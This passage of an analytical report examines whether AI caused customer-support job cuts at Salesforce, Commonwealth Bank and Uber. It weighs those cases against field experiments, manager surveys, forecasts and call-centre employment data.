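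These numbers are quite consistent. The AI conversations come to 375 for each of the 4,000 jobs, while the 5,000 remaining staff averaged 300 each. Staff should be handling fewer cases each if AI took the easier half. But Benioff counted conversations, so a customer who gives up on an AI agent and then asks for a person about the same problem would appear on both sides of his even split.

KTVU's *Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO Marc Benioff says* reports a milder account from a spokesperson, who said Salesforce was handling fewer support cases, no longer needed to "actively backfill support engineer roles", and had moved "hundreds of employees" into professional services, sales and customer success. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, people leaving and not being replaced would have to explain more than 3,000 of the lost jobs. Benioff was comparing the department with its size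 a year earlier, so about a third of it would have had to leave voluntarily within a year. Turnover that high is possible in customer support, but it would be surprising among engineers at a large software company. Layoffs or a reduction in contractors, neither of which the statement mentions, probably account for some of the difference.

Benioff was also selling Agentforce, and he called Salesforce its "customer zero." A department that had shrunk by 44% was a better advertisement for the product than one that had stopped filling vacancies. The number could still be accurate, but he had a reason to credit AI with all 4,000 job cuts, including any that Salesforce would have made anyway.

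Later reports say more about Salesforce's other departments than about support:

- In June 2026 it cut jobs in several product teams, among them the Agentforce team itself, according to Sunil (2026), in *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts*.
- A third round of the year, in August, affected 133 people in Washington state and San Francisco. Salesforce did not mention AI in the official filings, although Benioff credited it, as Stan (2026), in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*, points out.
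- In September it took the word "Agentforce" out of the names of its top products, a week before its annual conference (Dina (2026), in *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names*, found that Sales Cloud had its old name back).
- It made further cuts in November without disclosing how many, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'To Say I'm Gutted Is An Understatement'*.

The dropped name and the cuts to the Agentforce team are weak evidence that the AI agents had disappointed. Companies rename products for many reasons, and a team that has finished building something may need fewer people. Better evidence would be the current size of the support department and the share of cases that AI agents close without help, measured the same way as in 2025.

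### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

The Australian case is much smaller, but it is the only one in which someone outside management successfully challenged the company's evidence. In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest, put an AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line. The bot asked callers what they wanted and passed them to the right specialist where necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. A spokesperson said automating simple queries left staff free for complex ones.

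American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that in July the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 roles, 45 of which the voice bot would replace. The affected workers were the bank's own employees, in a business called Customer Service Direct. According to ITPro, the bank's evidence was that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

Even if that figure was right, it was a weak justification for 45 redundancies. It comes to about 44 calls a week for each job, or nine a working day. Uber's planning figures imply about 94 contacts a week for each support representative, more than twice as many. Bank calls may well take longer, and some need paperwork afterwards, but at 20 minutes each, nine calls take only three hours. The bank also had about 220 open frontline jobs in its retail division at the time, so it could have offered the 45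 employees other work before declaring anyone redundant.

Union members disputed the premise, reporting that calls were rising, managers were offering overtime, and team leaders had been told to answer the phones. The bank would not share its call volumes, so the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, according to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*.

The bank reversed the cuts in August, before the next hearing. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that it still needed the roles. It apologised to the 45 employees, who could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. According to the union, management admitted it had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for several months.

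Despite that admission, the voice bot may have worked. Suppose the line received 50,000 calls a week, the bot removed 2,000 (the only figure here that comes from the bank) and growing demand added 3,000. The bot would be saving work as promised, but staff would still have 1,000 more calls to handle each week. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, accused the bank of "using AI as a cover" for cost-cutting. A careless forecast would explain the known facts about as well. The bank could have settled the matter by publishing its call data.

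The reversal did not halt job cuts at the bank. Another 11 roles were saved soon afterwards, according to Finance Sector Union's *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues*, but those were in areas such as consumer finance and digital accessibility, not in phone support. By September 2026 the union had counted more than 1,000 jobs cut that year. According to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026), the bank said that more than 500 of the people affected had moved into other roles. Most of the rounds of cuts that article describes mainly affected technology staff, so they do not show that the bank had found another way to remove the 45 support jobs.

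Job cuts at Australian banks show how hard it is to separate AI from offshoring. The Finance Sector Union estimates that the banks shed more than 10,000 jobs in two years, many of them moved abroad or replaced by AI, and a parliamentary committee questioned the heads of the four largest banks about both in November 2026 (The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026)). The Commonwealth Bank had cut 283 technology jobs in July 2025 while advertising jobs with the same titles in India. The number replaced by Indian jobs became public only because of another union dispute. According to the union, the review that followed confirmed that Indian jobs were replacing only two of the 283, though the bank also withdrew 30 of the Indian advertisements.

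### How Uber compares

| | Klarna | Salesforce | Commonwealth Bank | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | February 2024 | About September 2025 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| Jobs | Work equal to 700 full-time staff; layoffs unclear | About 4,000 | 45 | 10% of the division; number undisclosed |
| Employer | Unclear | Not specified | The bank | Uber; effect on outsourced support unknown |
| Evidence that AI was doing the work | 2.3 million conversations in a month | About 1.5 million conversations | 2,000 fewer calls a week | None published with the cut |
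| AI conversations, or calls avoided, per job per month | About 3,300 | About 50, if the count began in January 2025 | About 190 | Unknown |
| What followed | Renewed hiring from May 2025; AI assistant kept | Hundreds redeployed; later cuts in other teams | Reversal in August 2025 | A cut of about 10% across the company in September |

The figures in the row for conversations per job vary so widely because support requests take very different amounts of time. A business customer with a broken Salesforce system may need hours of an engineer's time, while a shopper who wants a payment date needs a minute. The number of automated conversations at Uber would therefore not be enough to calculate how many jobs they replaced. Uber would also have to disclose how many of those requests the automated system resolved, and how long a support representative used to spend on that kind of request.

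Uber published no such count and no resolution rate. The other three companies introduced an AI system, claimed it was doing the work, and pointed to the jobs it had made unnecessary. Yethadka's plan, as described in the memo, was to simplify the organisation first so that AI could do more later. This makes Uber's position harder to disprove. The bank's staff could check the claim of fewer calls against their own queue, but no employee can check a prediction that a simpler division will make better use of software.

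Uber is also less likely to reverse itself publicly, because it never claimed that software had taken over the jobs and would have nothing to retract if it needed more people next year. It could hire them, or pay its contractors for more hours, and attribute the change to growth. That explanation might be true, since its trips rose by 18% in the year before the cut. The bank's mistake about rising demand is the one most relevant to Uber if the July cut included people who answer requests. If Uber removed only managers and coordinators, it would have the same number of support representatives as before to handle a surge in complaints.

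### Why the famous cases are a poor guide

These three companies may not be typical, because they became well known for other reasons. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public, Salesforce sells the technology it was praising, and the Commonwealth Bank faced a union willing to go to a tribunal. If a medium-sized insurer with no union and nothing to advertise replaced 45 people with a voice bot, few people outside the company would hear about it, whether or not the bot worked.

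Reversals are also more newsworthy than cuts that last. Suppose 200 companies cut support staff because of AI and 20 later rehire. If reporters cover ten of the reversals and only ten of the 180 cuts that lasted, half of the published cases will be reversals, even though only one in ten companies reversed its cuts. Published cases can also undercount reversals, because a company that quietly replaces its former employees with outsourced support is unlikely to announce it.

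Repeated coverage of the same company makes the evidence look larger than it is. CX Dive, CX Today and Information Age all cite Klarna as a company that cut support staff for AI and then returned to people, so their three articles add only one case. The examples also leave out companies that deny a link to AI. Telstra, the Australian telecoms company, said its plan to cut more than 500 jobs was not a result of its growing use of AI, and Uber said the same about its June cut. Neither counts as an AI layoff, even if AI played some part. To estimate how often such cuts last, researchers would need to choose the companies before knowing what happened to them, and then count the support staff at each, including outsourced workers.

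## What experiments, surveys and employment data show about AI in customer service

Experiments, surveys and employment data are a better guide to customer service in general than the cases of Klarna or the Commonwealth Bank, because researchers mostly choose whom to study before they know the result. So far, they have found a modest effect. In field studies, AI saved about 1% to 39% of the time spent on each customer. A fifth of the service managers in a 2025 survey had cut staff because of AI, and call centres worldwide employ about 5% fewer people than at the end of 2023.

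### Tools that help support representatives

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support representatives at a large software company and its subcontractors. During chats with customers, an AI tool suggested replies that the representatives could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare representatives who had it with those who were still waiting for it. Access to the tool raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average.

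Less experienced and less skilled representatives gained the most, resolving about 30% more issues an hour. A representative with two months' experience and the tool did as well as one with more than six months' experience and no tool. The best representatives became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly. The economists think the tool captured the best performers' habits and spread them to everyone else. When the tool broke down, people who had used it still worked faster than before, which suggests that they had learned some of those habits.

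The tool studied in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) is now old. The economists circulated their first draft in April 2023, so the tool ran on an early model from OpenAI's GPT family. The company didn't assign the tool at random. The economists also write that they did not design the study to measure employment, since they couldn't see how many people the company went on to hire.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran a randomised test of a similar tool in January and February 2024 and found much smaller gains. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 representatives in their first year at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. The tool suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and then a solution. Access to it shortened the average chat by 1.1%, or about five seconds, which is close to the six seconds Uber reported for its case summaries. Customers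 gave slightly higher ratings, but just as many came back with the same problem within three days.

One reason for the small effect is that the representatives ignored most of the suggestions. On an average day, they used a suggestion in 28.7% of their chats. Dividing the effect of access by that share gives a rough estimate of the effect of use. Access cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9%, which divided by 0.287 is 27.5%, almost the same as the paper's own estimate of 27.6%.

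The estimated effect of use is only 4.1% for the whole chat. Identifying the problem took about 36 seconds of a nearly eight-minute chat. Representatives may spend much of the rest contacting the seller or getting a refund approved, which suggested sentences don't speed up.

The best representatives again did worse with the tool. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers had to write back. They also spent longer away from each chat, which suggests the tool disrupted a routine that had worked well.

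### AI agents that close requests

An AI agent could save far more staff time, because a request it closes may need none. The best test of this also comes from Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2024 Alibaba randomly assigned 647 support representatives either to work as before or to supervise an AI agent. The agent took the standardised requests, and its supervisors handled the rest themselves.

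The AI finished only about 2% of all chats without a person taking over. It could handle 5.8% of chats, the ones that were simple enough, and it finished 35% of those on its own. The average chat became 3.2% shorter, and customers came back with the same problem about as often as before.

The table shows what happened to the 11,069 chats that the AI agent started. It compares each group with similar chats that a person handled from the beginning. Ratings are on a five-point scale.

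| How the chat went | Share of chats | Length | Customer rating | Customers who came back within a week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |
| Software escalated a problem the AI agent couldn't solve | 44.1% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) |
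| Software escalated because the customer was upset | 8.6% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points more |

Nearly two-thirds of the AI agent's attempts failed, and a failed attempt took more time than no attempt. Upset customers fared worst. They had usually been arguing with the software for a while before it transferred them to a supervisor, and the supervisors sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other escalations. Even customers whose problem the AI agent solved rated it much lower than they would have rated a person. Since these customers didn't contact support again more often, Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked the agent's manner rather than its answers.

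By a rough calculation, more than half of the time saved came from the 94% of chats that the AI agent did not handle. The staff supervising it had less to handle at once, so they paid more attention to these chats, which became 1.8% shorter and received slightly better ratings. If Alibaba had dismissed staff in proportion to the chats that the AI agent closed, the remaining staff would have been as busy as before, and the improvement would probably have disappeared.

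AI agents have improved a great deal since August 2024, so 2% is a poor estimate of what Uber's could do in July 2026. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, a paper from April 2026, reports a much larger saving. The developers trained their software on records of representatives accepting or rejecting its suggestions, then let it act alone on some requests. In the paper's live test, staff time per customer fell by 39%, from 227 seconds when people did everything to 139 seconds.

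Some of that saving may come from customers giving up, because the developers counted a session as automated if the software was waiting for an answer that the customer never sent.

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million users, has tested five AI agents on its customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of card delivery questions that needed no human rose by 29 percentage points with a new agent. But the bank compared this agent with its own earlier AI agents, so the result doesn't show how much human work any of them replaced. The new agent also scored ten points lower than expert staff when customers said whether they would recommend the bank, and the gap was wider for debt problems. Gupta and colleagues add that a company can improve such scores by passing the hard cases to people.

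Gupta and colleagues, who were not defending layoffs at Uber, offer useful support for Yethadka's technical claim that Uber had to fix its processes before it could scale AI. They write that developers often begin with the instructions for the model and add the data connections later, but that the opposite order works better. They also turned the bank's written staff procedures into step-by-step routines, as Uber says it does with its policies.

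### Why saving time need not cut jobs

Suppose 100 representatives resolve 200 requests an hour. If a tool makes them 15% more productive, they can resolve 230, and 87 of them could handle the original 200. But if requests grow by 18%, as Uber's trips did in the year before the cut, 236 arrive every hour and the company needs 103 people even with the tool.

The table uses the same calculation for the other results. It assumes that shortening a chat saves an equal amount of staff time, which is only roughly right because representatives often handle several chats at once.

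| Study | Effect | Staff needed if requests stay the same | Staff needed if requests grow by 18% |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (assistive tool) | 15% more issues resolved per hour | 87 | 103 |
| Ni and colleagues (assistive tool) | Chats 1.1% shorter | 99 | 117 |
| Wang and colleagues (supervised AI agent) | Chats 3.2% shorter | 97 | 114 |
| *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy* (partly independent software) | 39% less staff time per customer | 61 | 72 |

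Only the last of these would let a company growing as fast as Uber manage with fewer representatives. Uber's support requests may have grown more slowly than its trips, which would leave more room for cuts, or faster, because people ask more questions when they get answers in a minute instead of a day.

### What service managers told Gartner

Gartner, whose analyst Kathy Ross thought that Uber was preparing for AI rather than benefiting from it, surveyed 321 customer service managers in autumn 2025. In December, Gartner (2025) reported that 20% of them had cut the number of representatives because of AI. Another 55% had kept staffing stable while serving more customers, which is roughly in line with the last column of the table for a decent assistive tool at a growing company. Gartner also found that 42% were hiring for new jobs, such as designing AI's conversations with customers.

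In April, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% of managers had made layoffs because of AI or planned to make them by the end of March 2027. This figure and the 20% appear to come from the same survey, so the difference probably doesn't show a rise over time. The 20% counts reductions that had already happened, by any means, while the 31% includes planned layoffs but excludes jobs that disappear when people quit.

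Gartner reports that many more managers, 63%, were shrinking their frontline staff through attrition, meaning they did not replace people who left. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that only 20% had reduced staffing because of AI, unless many of the 63% had barely started or had other reasons.

Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts yearly staff turnover in American contact centres at 30% to 45%. At those rates, a company that stops hiring loses a tenth of its representatives in about three or four months without layoffs. Uber told investors in May that it was slowing its hiring, but it still laid people off in July. It may have wanted to cut jobs faster than attrition would allow, or the jobs it cut may have been ones that people seldom leave, such as management jobs, which would fit the San Francisco notices.

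Gartner's survey counts companies, so a bank that dismisses 5,000 people counts the same as a shop that dismisses three. It also relies on managers' own judgment of why they cut jobs. Managers who said "because of AI" could have meant that software had taken over the work, or that they wanted a simpler department in which software might do so later. A manager with Yethadka's plan could truthfully have answered yes even if software had replaced no one. The answers are also more than a year old.

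Surveys of businesses in general find much smaller effects. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites US Census data in which 5% of firms reported any effect of AI on employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. The difference is unsurprising, since language models are good at answering routine written questions and many of the firms in the Census survey hardly use AI.

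### Forecasts for 2027 and 2030

In February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. The announcement doesn't show how Gartner calculated the 50% figure. The forecast is also hard to check because the new jobs would have different titles. If a company dismisses 50 support representatives and later hires 30 "customer success specialists", it is unclear whether that counts as rehiring.

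In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that half of the organisations expecting to shrink their service workforce significantly would abandon those plans by 2027. In the accompanying poll of 163 managers, 95% planned to keep some human representatives, but a company could do that and still cut most of its service jobs.

Forrester, the research firm where Kate Leggett works, predicts much larger losses in *AI Will Reshape Customer Service Jobs In Dramatic Ways*, with AI eliminating 49% of current customer service jobs by 2030. CMOtech UK's *AI to wipe out 49% of customer service jobs by 2030* (2026) adds that Forrester expects new jobs supervising AI, so the workforce could shrink by less than 49%.

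For Forrester's forecast to come true, existing jobs would have to disappear at about 14% a year from May 2026, even if the forecast period runs to the end of 2030. Call centre employment has fallen by only about 2% a year since its peak. Staff turnover is high enough that companies could reach the 14% rate without many layoffs, but they would have to stop replacing a large share of the people who leave.

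Nicastro, in *AI Will Eliminate Nearly Half of All Customer Service Jobs by 2030*, reports Forrester's examples of AI resolving 90% of travellers' inquiries at Heathrow Airport and having a part in 96% of customer inquiries at Anthropic. The Anthropic figure can include inquiries that AI didn't resolve. Resolving 90% of inquiries also doesn't mean removing 90% of the work, because the remaining inquiries may take longer. If 90 out of 100 inquiries take two minutes each and the other ten take 20 minutes each, the easy ones take 180 minutes in total and the hard ones take 200, so software that resolves all the easy ones removes less than half of the work.

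Forrester's more modest prediction fits Uber better. *Predictions 2026* said that AI would not transform customer service that year, and that the year would be one of "simplifying, restructuring, and preparing". Yethadka's memo describes almost exactly that. The match could mean that Forrester foresaw what companies like Uber would need to do, or that managers and their advisers had come to use the same terms.

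### Jobs in call centres since 2023

Call centre employment grew for more than a decade and then started to fall. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, puts it 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent year-on-year fall was the steepest.

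The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Interest rates also rose and many companies cut costs in the same period, so the timing alone is weak evidence that AI was the cause. But Revelio Labs also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. The two had moved together before ChatGPT, but afterwards call centres stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. A general slump would have affected both, so the cause must be particular to call centres. AI is the obvious candidate, although better websites and apps could also have reduced the number of calls.

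American figures show a similar decline. According to Contact Center Pipeline, which cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the United States had 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and 2,753,000 by spring 2026, a fall of 3.7%. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that employers were advertising about 10% fewer customer service jobs than before the pandemic, while total job advertisements were above their pre-pandemic level.

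The Philippines, one of the main centres of outsourced support, is still adding outsourcing jobs. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts this growth with a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that customer support would be "totally gone". Outsourcing employment in the country nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to two million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. That averages nearly 8% growth a year. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that the country's industry association counted about 60,000 extra workers in 2025. If both counts cover the same firms, growth slowed to about 3% that year.

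A slowdown in the Philippines could coincide with a decline elsewhere. The association also counts firms that do other outsourced office work, such as bookkeeping, so its total can grow even if the number of people answering customers doesn't.

AI may have helped to move jobs abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour between countries more easily when language is less of a barrier. The study of the software company's assistive tool supports her point, because the tool improved the written English of representatives outside the United States. A company could therefore cut support staff in San Francisco because of AI and hire a contractor in Manila without automating any requests. No public evidence shows that Uber did this in July, but its accounts and layoff notices wouldn't reveal it.

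The contractors expect AI to reduce their costs. TP, one of the largest, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost-cutting, and the chief executive of its competitor TaskUs has said AI agents could cut the cost of support by 25% to 50%. Their employees have limited alternatives. Revelio Labs found that half of the call centre workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs moved to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only about one in nine moved to better-paid fields such as technical support or software.

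### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other employers. It ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two highest-ranked groups and rose by about 10% in the other three.

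Employment of the exposed young workers fell from 100 to 89. If it had kept pace, it would have risen to 110, so it ended 19% below that level. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Customer service is one of these exposed occupations, and SIEPR's charts of the same payroll data show that the number of young representatives fell while the number of older ones held steady or grew.

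Employers mostly produced this gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and that likelihood fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. Irwin and Brown (2026) similarly wrote in November, in *1m+ missing jobs*, that AI's effect on the whole American economy may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

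AI may not have caused the whole gap. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. They note that education could be a separate cause, or it could be part of how AI affects jobs, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. They also found a similar gap among occupations that don't require a degree, which are more relevant to customer service. But the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they call the results descriptive and say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

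The timing also makes it hard to blame AI for a hiring decline that began in 2022. SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations started to fall after US interest rates rose in March of that year, months before ChatGPT existed, when AI could do very little. By 2024 AI was much more capable, and SIEPR finds a direct effect more plausible from then on.

### What this can show about one company

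In both the survey and the payroll records, employers have mostly reduced staff by leaving jobs unfilled. Uber's executives described the same approach to investors in May and August. The July layoffs departed from that approach. Attrition among support representatives at Uber or its contractors could have removed more jobs than the layoffs did, without any announcement.

Assistive tools help beginners most, yet in payroll data, employment has fallen mainly among young workers. One possible explanation is that a company that can train a beginner in two months instead of six needs fewer of them in training at any time. Lower staff turnover may also reduce hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that new representatives were less likely to quit once they had the assistive tool. If yearly turnover among 1,000 representatives falls from 40% to 35%, the company hires 350 people a year instead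 of 400, so 50 young applicants miss out although nobody has lost a job.

Uber's 10% cut in one day is about five times the yearly fall in call centre employment, so the general trend can't explain it alone. The cut could still be a response to AI, because an average decline of 2% can include companies that cut 10% and many that cut nothing. Uber must have been well ahead of most companies in automating support or had other reasons to cut jobs.

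Gartner's survey found that 20% of service managers had cut staff because of AI, but it doesn't show what share of the cuts linked to AI were really caused by it, which is the figure needed to judge Uber's. Ross said in February that most recent reductions had more to do with economic conditions than with "automation alone", but gave no figure. SIEPR is also sceptical of attributing cuts to AI, and lists pandemic overhiring and the need to find money for AI among the other motives.

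The field studies covered people who answer customers, while Uber may have cut mainly managers and coordinators. AI could reduce the need for those jobs too. In *Generative AI at Work*, customers asked for a manager less often when their representative used AI, and new representatives learned from the software some of what a supervisor would have taught them. Forrester reports that contact centres already employ fewer team leaders because AI is taking over coaching and scheduling, but it gives no numbers. None of the experiments measured how many managers a support department needs once its representatives have AI.
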